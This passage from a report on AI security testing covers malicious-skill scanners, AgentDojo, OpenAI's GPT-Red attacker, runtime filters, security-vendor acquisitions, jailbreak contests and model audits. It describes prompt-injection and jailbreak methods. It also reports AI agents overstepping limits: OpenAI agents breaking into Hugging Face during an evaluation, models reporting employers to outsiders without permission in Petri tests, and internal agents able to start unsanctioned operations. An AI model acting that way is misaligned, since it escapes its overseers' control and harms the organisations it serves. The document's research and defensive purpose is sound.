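| *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026) | Cisco, default | 91% | 55% |
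| *The Devil Wears Markdown* | Cisco with a small language model | 85% | 67% |

Cisco's scanner caught almost nothing in one study and nearly everything in the other. The samples and settings differed, and *The Devil Wears Markdown* counted a skill as malicious if the default scanner raised even one alert, which catches more attacks but also raises many false alarms. The test was small, with 80 malicious and 60 harmless skills. Adding a language model made both figures worse, but the model was Qwen3 8B, which is far less capable than the best models of 2026.

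A scanner can easily achieve a high detection rate if it also flags many harmless skills. *MaliciousSkillBench* includes a simple classifier that learns which words are common in malicious skills. It caught 96 per cent of them but also flagged 62 per cent of harmless ones. In a marketplace of 1,000 skills, 80 would be malicious at roughly the rate found in Koi's February audit. A scanner with the default Cisco results would catch 73 of those and wrongly flag about 506 harmless skills, so about seven out of eight warnings would be false.

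Snyk reports much better results for MCP-Scan. Its detectors for critical problems caught 90 to 100 per cent of confirmed malicious skills and flagged none of 100 popular legitimate ones. But Snyk based its detection policies on behaviour it had seen in real malicious skills, so the same kinds of attack probably influenced both the scanner and the test. Popular skills may also be easier to recognise as harmless than obscure ones.

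### Scoring the task as well as the attack

AgentDojo, a test environment that researchers at ETH Zurich and Invariant Labs published in 2024, measures an agent's usefulness as well as its security, because an agent can resist every prompt injection by doing nothing. It has 97 realistic tasks, such as paying a bill from a simulated bank account, and 629 security tests that combine a task with an attacker's goal. In each test, the injection is in something the agent reads while doing the task, such as a bill or an email.

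AgentDojo reports three figures: the share of tasks an agent completes when nobody attacks it, the share it still completes correctly when an injection is present, and the attack success rate. An agent that refuses everything scores zero on all three, so readers can easily see that its apparent security comes from refusing. The figures also help identify agents that resist an attack only because they are too weak to carry out the injected task.

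Ordinary code checks the simulated accounts and inboxes afterwards, for example to see whether money went to the attacker. This avoids many of the evaluator errors described in the previous section, because the code doesn't have to interpret the agent's reply. But the code can detect only the outcomes its developers anticipated, and a company's real tools may behave differently from the simulated ones. Beurer-Kellner and Fischer co-wrote AgentDojo, so they were working on prompt injection against agents well before they disclosed the problem with tool descriptions.

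Tencent's open-source AI-Infra-Guard focuses more on the software around the model. It sends requests to a service, compares the responses with stored fingerprints to identify the program and version, and looks up published vulnerabilities for that version. This works for a flaw such as CVE-2026-25253, where an old version number is enough to show that an installation needs an update, but it can't show what a fully updated agent would do with a malicious email. AI-Infra-Guard can also use language models to review the code of MCP servers and skills, and can send jailbreak prompts to a model.

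### GPT-Red

OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), published on 15 July, describes a model trained to find such attacks by sending one, observing the response and trying again. During training, it played against a group of defending models in simulated settings. For each setting, OpenAI specified what the attacker could control, such as part of a web page or the body of an email, and what counted as success. OpenAI rewarded GPT-Red for successful attacks, and the defenders for resisting them and completing their original task, so the defenders could not do well by refusing all work.

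OpenAI compared GPT-Red with human red teamers in a copy of a published prompt injection contest, using scenarios GPT-Red had not been trained on. Against the older model GPT-5.1, GPT-Red succeeded in 84 per cent of scenarios and the human red teamers in 13 per cent. The difference may partly reflect how many attempts each side made.

In a more realistic test, GPT-Red attacked an agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It practised on a simulation and then used its attack on the real agent. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents too, and cancel another customer's order. OpenAI reported the weaknesses and said new safeguards were being tested.

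OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. An early version of GPT-Red had discovered a type of attack that worked more than 95 per cent of the time on GPT-5.1 but less than 10 per cent of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. Only 0.05 per cent of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections worked on the new model. OpenAI found no loss of general ability or increase in unnecessary refusals.

The 0.05 per cent figure probably makes the model look more secure than it is, because OpenAI had trained it to resist the same attacker. The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* reports that about 3.8 per cent of a stronger set of injections still succeeded. If each attempt independently had that chance of success, an attacker who made 50 attempts would have an 86 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

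GPT-Red depends much less on published case studies than most tools in this field, because it generates its own attacks and learns from the results. But OpenAI keeps it internal so that criminals can't use it. Other companies can benefit from the more robust models but cannot run GPT-Red on their own agents.

### PyRIT's gaps

Companies can run Microsoft's PyRIT themselves, but it was built mainly to test a model's replies. On 15 June 2026, the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, published *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* with the OWASP AI Exchange. The paper compares PyRIT with a guide that covers 12 kinds of threat to agents. The Alliance considers PyRIT strong at automated conversations, scoring and record-keeping, but weaker at testing an agent's actions.

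| Requirement | PyRIT's support, according to the Alliance |
|---|---|
| Attempts to change the agent's goal over a conversation | Supported |
| Attempts to gain a more powerful role | Supported through custom prompts |
| False memories | Supported, but judged only from replies |
| Misuse of tools | Partial: it does not observe actual tool use |
| Behaviour over long tasks | Partial: testers must look for changes themselves |
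| The agent's internal state | Not supported |
| Coordination between several agents | Not supported |

In one suggested test, PyRIT tells the model that it has become an administrator and asks for restricted information. A scorer then checks whether the model refused. This can reveal that the model accepts false claims about authority, but not whether the application would have let the agent open the restricted database. A refusal doesn't show that the agent is safe either. Koc and colleagues cite research showing that a model that gives safe written answers may still make unsafe tool calls.

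The Alliance rates PyRIT's support for testing individual prompts to agents at 80 per cent and for checking whole agent systems at 40 per cent. These figures are rough judgements of coverage, not detection rates. Some criticisms may be out of date because the evaluation uses GPT-4 and refers to PyRIT's "orchestrators", which later versions replaced with the "executors" described earlier.

The Alliance recommends adding connections to common agent software, tests for groups of agents, and ways to track changes in an agent's memory. For now, a tester who wants to know which tools an agent used must combine PyRIT with the agent's own logs or a simulated environment.

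### What is still hard to test

Long tasks are slow and expensive to repeat. A scan of 300 one-minute conversations takes five hours if they run one after another, but 300 eight-hour tasks would take 100 days. Testers can run them in parallel, but they still have to pay for the computing. An agent may also read a malicious instruction early in a task and act on it much later, so investigators have to search a long record for the cause.

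Testing agents or tools separately can miss problems that arise only when they are used together. Invariant's trusted email tool worked properly until the malicious calculator was connected to the same agent. An agent with 10 tools has 45 possible pairs, and one with 50 tools has 1,225. MCP-Scan can search tool descriptions for references to other tools, but a subtler influence might appear only when the agent does a particular job.

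Memory lets an attack outlast the conversation it began in. MITRE found that OpenClaw stored web text, users' commands and skill output in the same way, with no record of how far to trust each one and no expiry date. To test this weakness properly, a tester would plant a false memory, start a new session and check whether the agent acted on the memory. The tester would also have to clear the memory before the next attempt, or one test could affect another.

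A skill's behaviour can also change after a scan. Snyk found that 2.9 per cent of ClawHub skills, and 21 per cent of the confirmed malicious ones, downloaded instructions or code from elsewhere when they ran. A skill's author can replace that material without editing the skill. ClawHub's daily scans would find a change in the skill's own files but could miss a change on the author's server.

Permissions differ from one installation to the next, so a general scan can't measure the damage an attack would do. *MATRA* starts with what the owner could lose, such as customers' personal details, and draws an attack tree, a diagram of the steps that could lead to that loss. The assessor then estimates how likely each route is in the owner's installation. Suppose a malicious email gets the agent to look for customer data one time in five, and the agent sends the data out in half of those cases, for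 an overall chance of 10 per cent. If the owner blocks connections to unfamiliar servers and the agent then sends the data out in only one in 20 of those cases, the overall chance falls to 1 per cent, even though the model is as easy to fool as before.

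## 2019 to 2026: companies founded to secure models, and who bought them

Most of the companies that published attacks on agents already sold security products. Two companies trace their origins to 2019 attacks involving their founders. HiddenLayer's founders were working at Cylance when researchers bypassed its malware detector, and Dreadnode's founders carried out the attack on Proofpoint's mail filter. Most of the other well-known companies in the field grew out of university research or software for building and testing AI. By late 2026, larger companies had bought, or agreed to buy, many of the companies in the field.

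### From Cylance to HiddenLayer

Christopher Sestito led threat research at Cylance in 2019. He recalled in a 2023 interview on the security sales podcast Sales Bluebird that he led the response to the bypass with Tanner Burns and James Ballard. The three then worked together at the security companies Agari and Qualys before founding HiddenLayer in 2022. Dark Reading's *Startup Aims to Secure AI Machine Learning Development* gives the launch date as 19 July. That was four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the chatbot boom can't explain why they started the company.

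The founders have told this story since the launch, when, according to DEVOPSdigest's *HiddenLayer Emerges from Stealth*, they said the attack had made them realise that any organisation using machine learning could face the same problem. All the accounts come from the founders, who benefit from a good story, and the launch came three years after the attack. But nobody disputes that they worked at Cylance, and one of their first products fits the story well. It monitors a deployed model's inputs and outputs for signs that someone is probing it for weaknesses, as Sestito says happened in the attack on Cylance.

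It is less clear that this product would have stopped the attack, because someone who wants to bypass an antivirus program can test a copy on their own computer, where the vendor may not be able to watch.

Researchers at Skylight developed the Cylance bypass, which failed on about a tenth of the malware in their own larger test. HiddenLayer's website gives a more alarming account, in which "attackers" had files that could evade detection and "infect every Cylance customer". Dark Reading's article about the company's launch correctly attributes the bypass to researchers.

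### From Proofpoint to Dreadnode

Will Pearce and Nick Landers came to machine learning security from a consultancy that clients hired to break into their networks. They noticed more and more machine learning systems in those networks. In *Dreadnode*, an interview published by Decibel, one of their investors, they explain that they combined early academic techniques with their own experience to attack Proofpoint's filter. The research "lacked any of the normal academic rigor, but it worked".

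Pearce went on to lead AI red teaming at Microsoft, where he wrote Counterfit, and then at NVIDIA, according to the podcast Found in the Rockies. He and Ram Shankar Siva Kumar wrote Microsoft's announcement of the tool, according to Security Unlocked. There is no good evidence that Landers worked on Counterfit. Pearce and Landers founded Dreadnode.

The Proofpoint attack gave Dreadnode's founders expertise and a reputation, but they give other reasons for starting the company. They told Decibel that each advance in AI had increased demand for testing at companies such as Microsoft, NVIDIA and Google. They also expected AI to change hacking, and thought that people with bad intentions would develop the ability to hack with AI if nobody else did. Dreadnode's products therefore help clients attack AI systems and use AI to attack other systems. Its first platform, Crucible, is a training site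 where thousands of people have practised attacking models.

Both histories support the claim that attacks led to the founding of vendors, though not quite in the way TechTalks suggested in 2020. As with Counterfit, the founders learned from attacks they had carried out or cleaned up after, not from published case studies. The catalogue was more useful to them later. Sestito told Sales Bluebird that the Cylance attack was novel in 2019, but that MITRE ATLAS now helped explain such attacks. He said ATLAS listed more than 60 techniques and that HiddenLayer had built its product to address all of them. Microsoft and IBM, which had both worked on the 2020 matrix, later invested in HiddenLayer through their venture funds.

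### Companies with other origins

Yaron Singer, who co-founded Robust Intelligence, was a professor at Harvard. In *A Robust Safeguard for Generative AI*, an article for the investment firm Sequoia, Warner credits Robust Intelligence with the industry's first "AI firewall", another name for a runtime filter. Mindgard is a spin-out from Lancaster University in England.

Protect AI's founders had run machine learning businesses at large technology companies, including Amazon. Lakera, a Swiss company, became known for Gandalf, an online game in which players try to talk a chatbot into revealing a password. The players' attempts gave Lakera a large supply of attacks.

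Promptfoo started as an open-source framework for evaluating prompts and model behaviour and later became a commercial testing platform, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to acquire Promptfoo to expand AI application testing capabilities* (2026). A developer who already had software for checking whether a chatbot gave good answers could use much of it to check whether the chatbot resisted attacks.

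The founders of Gray Swan, a Pittsburgh company, include researchers at Carnegie Mellon University who in 2023 published an automated way to find strings of text that bypass the safeguards of several commercial chatbots. The company is a mixed case because the attack affected real products but began as academic research, not as an incident.

### Gray Swan's Arena

Gray Swan also pays people to produce new attacks. In September 2024 it opened the Arena, a website where contestants compete for prize money by getting AI models to break their rules. Its online community grew to about 15,000 people, according to Kahn's *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (2026). The best performer on the original site was a lawyer from Melbourne.

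Contestants jailbroke models from every vendor in the first competition. According to Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, some Chinese open models took only minutes to jailbreak, while models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic took many hours, though usually no more than about a day. Fredrikson has an interest in showing that models need security testing, because his company sells it, but he also told Kahn that the models had since become substantially more robust.

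Gray Swan relaunched the Arena on 20 October 2026 with a contest to hide instructions in material that an agent reads. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored $300,000 in prizes, and new scenarios appeared each week until 2 November. These attacks require more technical skill than fooling a chatbot, and Fredrikson said fewer people were both able and willing to carry them out. The new site has exercises for beginners partly for this reason.

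A contest lets model makers discover attacks without waiting for a criminal to use them or a researcher to write them up. Other toolmakers may get less from it. Gray Swan also runs private arenas for AI companies, sometimes with models without safeguards, and participants sign nondisclosure agreements, so the attacks they find there may never become public case studies.

The contests themselves could cause harm. Fredrikson responds that the public site offers only models with safeguards, in simulated environments that Gray Swan and outside testers have tried to escape from. The company monitors what the agents do and requires a human participant to direct each one. It bans anyone who ignores an agent that misbehaves.

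### What a commercial platform contains

Start-ups often began with one or two products. HiddenLayer had a file scanner and a monitoring tool in 2023. By 2026 its platform also included an inventory and simulated attacks, according to AI Engineer's *AI Security*. In a quarterly report, Palo Alto Networks, a large American security company, lists five parts of its Prisma AIRS platform: model security, posture management (checking that systems are set up safely), red teaming, runtime security and agent security. Most of these functions fit into the following groups.

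| Part | What it does | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Finds and lists the models and agents that a company uses | Can miss systems that staff use without permission |
| File scanning | Looks for hidden code and unexpected changes in model files | Does not test the model's answers |
| Automated attacks | Tests models and applications before release | Misses weaknesses that none of its attacks exploit |
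| Runtime filter | Checks inputs and outputs while people use the system | Stops some harmless requests and misses some attacks |
| Agent controls | Restrict or stop an agent's actions | Somebody must decide which actions are acceptable |

The inventory fills the gap that Pearce complained about in 2021. It has to update itself to be useful, because a handmade list can go out of date overnight. Sestito told Sales Bluebird that some companies kept one model for years, while others created a new one for every customer every night.

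Sestito compared the file scanner to antivirus software for models. A company can also record the approved state of a model and have the scanner check that the version in use still matches it. Apart from this check, the scanner does a similar job to free ones such as ModelScan.

Otto (2026), in *CrowdStrike moves to acquire Fiddler and Dreadnode*, reports that Dreadnode's platform automatically runs more than 100 known attack methods, ranks the problems it finds by severity and matches them to OWASP and NIST standards. Agent Security Index's *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (2026) instead lists more than 70 attack strategies, 600 ways of transforming an attack and 130 scorers. These numbers depend on what one counts as a separate method, so they are a poor way to compare products. The phrase "known attack methods" suggests that commercial tools draw much of their content from published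 attacks, as garak does.

Agent controls are the newest part. HiddenLayer's version connects to programming agents and can remove passwords from text, detect prompt injection and block unsafe commands. CrowdStrike, another large security company, has introduced a "kill switch" that lets a person stop any agent. The switch works outside the model, so an agent can't override or rewrite it. This is an advantage over telling a model to stop, but someone still has to notice that the agent is doing something wrong.

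### How a runtime filter works

A filter usually sits between the user and the model. When a prompt arrives, the filter may first undo simple disguises, such as encoded text, and compare the result with known attacks. A classifier trained on examples of attacks and ordinary prompts then scores the prompt. If the score is above a threshold set by the operator, the filter blocks the prompt or alerts someone. Many filters check the model's reply in the same way before the user sees it. With an agent, the filter also needs to check the web pages, emails and tool results that the agent reads.

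Lowering the threshold lets the operator catch more attacks but also produces more false alarms. As with scanners for model files, most alarms will be false if attacks are rare, even if the filter seems accurate. Suppose a company receives a million prompts, of which 100 are attacks, and its filter detects 95 per cent of attacks and wrongly flags 1 per cent of ordinary prompts. The filter will flag 95 attacks and 9,999 ordinary prompts.

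| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Ordinary prompts | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,094 | 989,906 | 1,000,000 |

Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms are real, or about one in 106. The general formula is:

share of alarms that are real = d · p / (d · p + f · (1 − p))

Here d is the detection rate, f is the false-alarm rate and p is the share of prompts that are attacks. With d = 0.95, f = 0.01 and p = 0.0001, the answer is 0.94 per cent.

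At one minute per alarm, staff would need 168 hours to check them all. If the filter blocked prompts automatically instead, it would reject about 10,000 legitimate requests. Even detecting every attack would add only five real alarms. For half of the alarms to be real, the filter could wrongly flag only about one ordinary prompt in 10,500, roughly a hundredth of the rate in the example. A buyer should therefore ask first about the false-alarm rate and how the vendor measured it, because a vendor that tests its filter on equal numbers of attacks and ordinary prompts could truthfully report that 99 per cent of its alarms were real.

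One remedy is to send every alarm to a second filter. If the second has the same error rates and makes its mistakes independently, about 90 attacks and 100 ordinary prompts will set off both. That means far fewer false alarms, but five more missed attacks. In practice the reduction in false alarms will probably be smaller, because filters trained on similar examples tend to make similar mistakes.

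Another remedy is to look at a user's behaviour over time, as HiddenLayer's monitoring product does. Suppose the filter raises an alarm about a user only after flagging three of their last ten prompts. If errors are independent, an ordinary user has about a one in 9,000 chance of triggering the alarm, while someone who sends ten attacks is almost certain to trigger it. But errors often aren't independent, and a doctor who asks about overdoses all day could set off the filter repeatedly. An attacker can also spread attempts over several accounts.

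In published tests, attackers who study a filter and adjust their prompts to it have usually found a way past it.

### Who bought the companies

From 2024 onwards, large security vendors began to buy these start-ups.

| Announced | Buyer | Company bought |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Cisco | Robust Intelligence |
| April 2025 | Palo Alto Networks | Protect AI |
| August 2025 | SentinelOne | Prompt Security |
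| September 2025 | F5 | CalypsoAI |
| September 2025 | Check Point | Lakera |
| November 2025 | Zscaler | SPLX |
| March 2026 | OpenAI | Promptfoo |
| August 2026 | Anaconda | Enkrypt AI |
| November 2026 | CrowdStrike | Dreadnode (agreed) |

The clearest official price is for Protect AI, which Palo Alto Networks finished buying on 22 July 2025 for $634.5 million, including $607.4 million in cash, according to its annual report (Palo Alto Networks, 2025). OpenAI did not disclose what it paid for Promptfoo, which had raised $23 million from investors and employed just over 20 people, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI's Promptfoo Deal Plugs Agentic AI Testing Gap*.

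CrowdStrike did not disclose a price for Dreadnode either. Otto cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that put it at $95 million, compared with $400 million for Fiddler AI, which CrowdStrike agreed to buy at the same time. Fiddler's software records and explains what agents do after deployment. The difference in price may reflect the companies' size and revenue rather than the relative value of monitoring and testing. The Dreadnode purchase had not closed by 9 November, and CrowdStrike expected to complete it in the quarter ending in January 2027.

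On 23 November CrowdStrike also agreed to buy Zscaler, which owns SPLX, for about $43.9 billion in shares (24/7 Wall St., *CrowdStrike's Record Q3 Overshadowed by $43.9B Zscaler Deal*, 2026). Kelly's *Zscaler was the biggest network asset still for sale* (2026) describes network security as the main attraction, so SPLX was at most a minor consideration. Regulators still have to review the deal. If both purchases go through, CrowdStrike will own two of the six commercial red-teaming platforms that Agent Security Index compares.

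These deals are a small share of the security industry's mergers and acquisitions. SecurityWeek counted 426 in 2025, of which 13 involved AI companies, up from eight in 2024.

The buyers mostly explain their purchases by the spread of AI. Palo Alto Networks (2025) cited the "rapid proliferation" of AI when it completed the Protect AI deal. OpenAI (2026) said that companies using AI agents for real work needed systematic testing and records for oversight and accountability. Otto attributes CrowdStrike's purchases to a security gap that has widened as companies adopt agents. None of these explanations depends on a particular attack. Attacks were part of the reason at least two of the start-ups were founded, but wider use of AI seems to have been a much stronger reason to buy them.

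### What changed for customers

The most obvious benefit of an acquisition is wider distribution. A start-up has to persuade each customer to meet it, test its product and approve it as a new supplier. Palo Alto Networks already has customers in more than 180 countries, including almost all of the 100 largest American companies, and can offer AI security to those who buy its firewalls. This addresses one obstacle in Microsoft's 2020 survey, in which few organisations were ready to assign staff to the problem.

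Some evidence suggests that customers are paying. According to 24/7 Wall St., CrowdStrike's chief executive, George Kurtz, said that Falcon Guardian, the company's product for securing AI agents, had passed $100 million in annual recurring revenue within a year. That is a lot for a new product but little for CrowdStrike, which had $1.58 billion in revenue in a single quarter. Revenue doesn't measure how well the product works.

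OpenAI's purchase of Promptfoo creates a possible conflict of interest, because many people use Promptfoo to test and compare models from OpenAI and its competitors. OpenAI could neglect attacks that work especially well on its own models, or give its own platform the best features. TechInformed's *OpenAI moves to bring Promptfoo into Frontier* reports that OpenAI promised to continue developing the open-source project and that Promptfoo promised to keep supporting models from many providers. Neither company published a timetable for moving Promptfoo's features into Frontier, OpenAI's platform for building agents.

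So far the project looks healthy. Its latest release was on 25 October 2026, and developers were still changing the code two weeks later. In November it had about 27,000 stars on GitHub, roughly three times the number in Databricks' 2025 list, while the counts for garak and PyRIT had each grown by about two-thirds. People rarely remove a star, so a loss of trust would be slow to show in the count. The licence is a better safeguard, since it lets anyone copy the code and continue the project independently. Microsoft, NVIDIA and Meta have the same conflict of interest as OpenAI, since they also make both models and open-source tools for testing them.

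Commercial products are harder to inspect than garak or Promptfoo, whose code a buyer can read to find out why a test failed. With a commercial product, the buyer usually has to ask the vendor. Of the six red-teaming platforms in Agent Security Index's comparison, only Enkrypt AI publishes its prices, at $149 or $1,499 a month for its standard paid plans. The comparison covers features but has no test results. Vendors can reasonably keep some attacks private, because publishing them would help attackers and let developers train models to pass the test, but these reasons don't apply to error rates.

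### Vendors and alarming stories

Vendors also profit when potential customers are worried. In 2023 Sestito told Sales Bluebird that many of the models in public repositories were compromised and that HiddenLayer had found more than 500 examples. The number may be right, but "many" is misleading, because in 2026 Ali and Case found only about one malicious model in 2,600 on Hugging Face. Sestito also said that companies were most likely to be attacked through a download from such a repository, and one of HiddenLayer's two products at the time scanned downloaded models.

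Sestito responds to doubts about motive by saying that the founders did not set out to start a business. He says they had found a real problem, and a company seemed the best way to solve it. Their years of work on the subject make this believable. But sincere people can overestimate a danger they have spent years studying, and a company that depends on sales has little reason to correct them.

Pearce and Landers defend publishing and automating attacks because, they say, "offense drives defense". They told Decibel that the sooner people understood an attack, the sooner they could detect it and respond. The Proofpoint case partly supports this argument, since customers learned to remove the scores from their email headers. The argument is weaker for attacks that nobody knows how to stop, because publishing them may help attackers immediately and defenders only much later.

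A case study can be worth taking seriously even when a vendor stands to gain from it. HiddenLayer's researchers supplied one of the OpenClaw attacks in MITRE ATLAS, for example, and anyone with a copy of the software could check whether it worked. Claims about how often attacks happen, which are the most likely to persuade someone to buy a product, are much harder for outsiders to check.

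## 2023 to 2026: tools for auditing models

A customer who can't check a vendor's claims may want an auditor to check them. A developer can run a scanner, fix what seems urgent and forget the rest, but an audit is usually read by people who didn't see the testing, such as buyers, regulators or courts. They have to be able to rely on it, so the auditor has to supply much more than a list of successful attacks.

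### What an audit needs

An auditor needs to know the criteria before starting an audit. They must be specific enough to test, such as "no more than 2 per cent of these 500 attacks succeed, as judged by two people", rather than vague claims like "the model is robust". The auditor also needs enough access to the system to test them.

Independence is harder to define. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) calls for evaluators who have expertise in testing advanced models and hold no equity in the company they assess. *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (Ojewale, Steed and colleagues, 2024) also counts a company's own auditors as independent if they work separately from its product and engineering teams, but warns that internal audits can give false assurance.

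An audit also needs a record that others can check. It should include the model version, the prompts and replies, how the auditor judged them, and any access requests the company refused. Finally, somebody must be able to act on a bad result, for example by delaying a release, imposing a fine or refusing to buy the model.

### Queries, weights, data and logs

The kind of access limits the conclusions an auditor can draw.

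| Access | What an auditor can establish | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Queries to the finished model | That a particular attack works, and roughly how often | Whether untried attacks work, and what caused a failure |
| Weights | How the model withstands gradient attacks and further training | What it learned from and how the company uses it |
| Training data and earlier versions | Whether the data contain private or suspicious records, and when a behaviour first appeared | Whether the behaviour has done harm in use |
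| Logs, monitoring records and staff | What the model did in real use and whether anyone noticed | Anything that nobody recorded or mentioned |

An auditor can prove that a weakness exists just by querying the model. A journalist whom Ojewale and colleagues interviewed preferred to work from outside, because inside access "can actually be a trap" that gives a limited view. But queries reveal little about rare events. Suppose an agent misbehaves once in 100,000 tasks. An auditor who runs 1,000 tests has about a 1 per cent chance of seeing this. The company's log of a million real tasks would contain about ten cases, though the auditor would need a way to find them.

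Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that external evaluators have usually started too late. Until recently, they often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. Apollo points out that tests of a final version could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Such tests also don't examine the company's own procedures, including whether its monitoring covers every place where staff use the model. Apollo was trying to become an embedded evaluator when it published the paper, but its argument about timing is still sound.

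### 390 audit tools

Ojewale and colleagues catalogued 390 tools between August 2022 and September 2023 and interviewed 35 practitioners from 24 organisations. They counted checklists and statements of principle as tools, as well as software, and sorted them into seven stages of an audit.

| Stage | Purpose | Tools |
|---|---|---|
| Harms discovery | Decide which systems and harms to investigate | 43 |
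| Standards | Choose principles and criteria | 184 |
| Transparency infrastructure | Get controlled access to a company's models or data | 12 |
| Data collection | Gather evidence without the company's help | 42 |
| Performance analysis | Measure and explain a model's behaviour | 116 |
| Audit communication | Present the results | 2 |
| Advocacy | Press for change | 13 |

These figures come from the paper's text. A table in the paper gives slightly higher figures for most stages, such as 194 for standards and 126 for performance analysis. Both sets add up to more than 390, probably because some tools serve more than one stage.

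The attack library Foolbox is listed under performance analysis, so the software described in earlier sections belongs mostly to that one stage of the seven. The standards category has many tools, but only 8 per cent of them include any code or data. A practitioner at a civil society group asked "What are we auditing for?" about the new audit laws.

The counts are an imperfect measure of need. Two tools for communicating results might be enough if most auditors can manage with a word processor. Having only 12 tools for access is a more serious shortage, because only a company that runs a model can open it to inspection. Businesses had built three-quarters of these tools. Some companies ask auditors to explain their purpose before granting access, which gives the company time to prepare. One interviewee complained that companies usually admitted people "willing to say nice things" about the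 technology.

Auditors who collect their own data avoid this problem, but they often have to write programs that gather material from websites, and these break whenever a site changes. Such tools are easier to share. About 74 per cent of the data collection tools were open source, compared with 25 per cent of the tools for access.

The interviewees were the researchers' own contacts and people those contacts recommended, all in North America and Europe. Many audited systems for unfair treatment rather than resistance to attack. Security auditors might therefore rank the gaps differently, though they would probably still need access.

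*Technical AI Governance in Practice*, a 2025 workshop paper, raises the count to over 400 tools and reaches the same conclusion about the focus on evaluation. It adds that even the evaluation tools often test models in a single language and out of context. It also cites 35 interviews, so it adds more to the catalogue of tools than to the evidence about what auditors need.

### Inspect and Petri

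Two open-source tools released after that survey help auditors keep a record of their work and search for unexpected behaviour. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, released Inspect in 2024. The main parts of an Inspect test are a dataset of prompts, a "solver" that sets how the model should tackle them, and a "scorer", which is Inspect's name for an evaluator. A person still has to choose the criteria for scoring. The solver can simply ask one question or let the model work as an agent with tools. Inspect saves every message, tool call and score in a log. A second auditor can read the log to see why the model failed, or run the same test on another model.

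Anthropic released Petri in October 2025. It runs on Inspect and uses one language model, the auditor, to investigate another, the target. A third model acts as judge. One of Anthropic's own trials examined whether models would report an employer's wrongdoing to outsiders without permission. Such a test goes roughly as follows:

1. A researcher describes the situation in a few sentences of ordinary English.
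2. The auditor invents a company, writes the target's standing instructions and gives it imaginary tools, such as email and a file search.
3. The target starts its assigned work. Whenever it uses a tool, the auditor makes up the result, and so gradually reveals evidence of wrongdoing.
4. If the conversation leads nowhere, the auditor can return to an earlier point and try something else.
5. The judge reads the whole conversation and scores it for behaviours such as deception.
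6. The researcher reads the conversations with the most worrying scores.

Some models tried to report the company even when the supposed wrongdoing was plainly harmless, such as releasing clean water into the sea. Anthropic suggested that the models might be following a familiar story pattern rather than weighing the harm. A fixed set of prompts about real crimes would probably have missed this.

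Petri makes exploration easier, but the result depends on two language models besides the target. The judge can make the same kinds of error as a scanner's evaluator, and the target may behave differently if it recognises an invented company as a test. Neither Petri nor Inspect ensures that its user is independent, so a developer can run Petri on its own model and publish only the favourable results.

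### Why a scanner is not an audit

After a 2024 summit in Seoul, twelve AI companies published frameworks for managing catastrophic risks from their models. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored these frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 per cent (Cohere) to 34 per cent (Anthropic), with a median of 18 per cent.

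NVIDIA got no credit for garak, its widely known scanner, under the criterion on open-ended testing by outsiders. The criterion concerns people from outside the company who look for dangers that nobody has listed yet, but garak mostly runs known attacks, and NVIDIA's own staff can run it. The score doesn't measure how well garak works. It also doesn't prove that NVIDIA never invites outsiders, because Stelling and colleagues assessed written commitments, not actual practice.

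Most of the other companies scored close to zero for commitments to look for unknown risks, and seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. Stelling and colleagues also criticise phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate", which most companies used for important decisions such as pausing development. Such wording makes it hard for an auditor to show that a company has broken a commitment. Better commitments seem feasible, since a company that adopted the best practice among the twelve on every criterion would score 54 per cent.

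### Outside evaluators in 2026

METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, has tried several kinds of access. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR examined one of Anthropic's risk reports using passages missing from the public version, a draft internal review and written answers to more than two dozen questions. METR saw more than the public could, but it still relied on Anthropic's answers.

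In February and March 2026 METR ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited written reasoning, and to private information about how staff used and monitored them. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, AI agents inside the companies could plausibly have started small operations without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them hard to stop.

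METR acknowledged that any company could have withdrawn from the pilot without the public finding out, and that its dependence on good relations with the companies made it slower to object to redactions. It also acknowledged leaving out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. However, the companies had no right to approve the final report, which METR considered an improvement on earlier arrangements.

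Outside evaluators' access widened after the break-in at Hugging Face. In September Anthropic committed to stronger outside assessment, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access". Both companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, pledging to work with outside auditors or evaluators. The break-in probably influenced these promises, but political pressure may have too.

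On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. The team has six members and Anthropic cannot veto its reports (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), though it can remove confidential details. Three weeks later METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR had the right to disclose this, and listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

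A British parliamentary committee asked Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the missing information could help rival developers and that Anthropic would not share it with the committee. White accepted that withholding it made METR's work hard for others to verify. METR had excellent access by the standards of earlier audits, but readers still have to take much of its report on trust.

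OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four outside assessors. The table draws on the assessors' announcements and on OpenAI's descriptions as quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

| Assessor | Subject | Notable terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers | Six people for four months |
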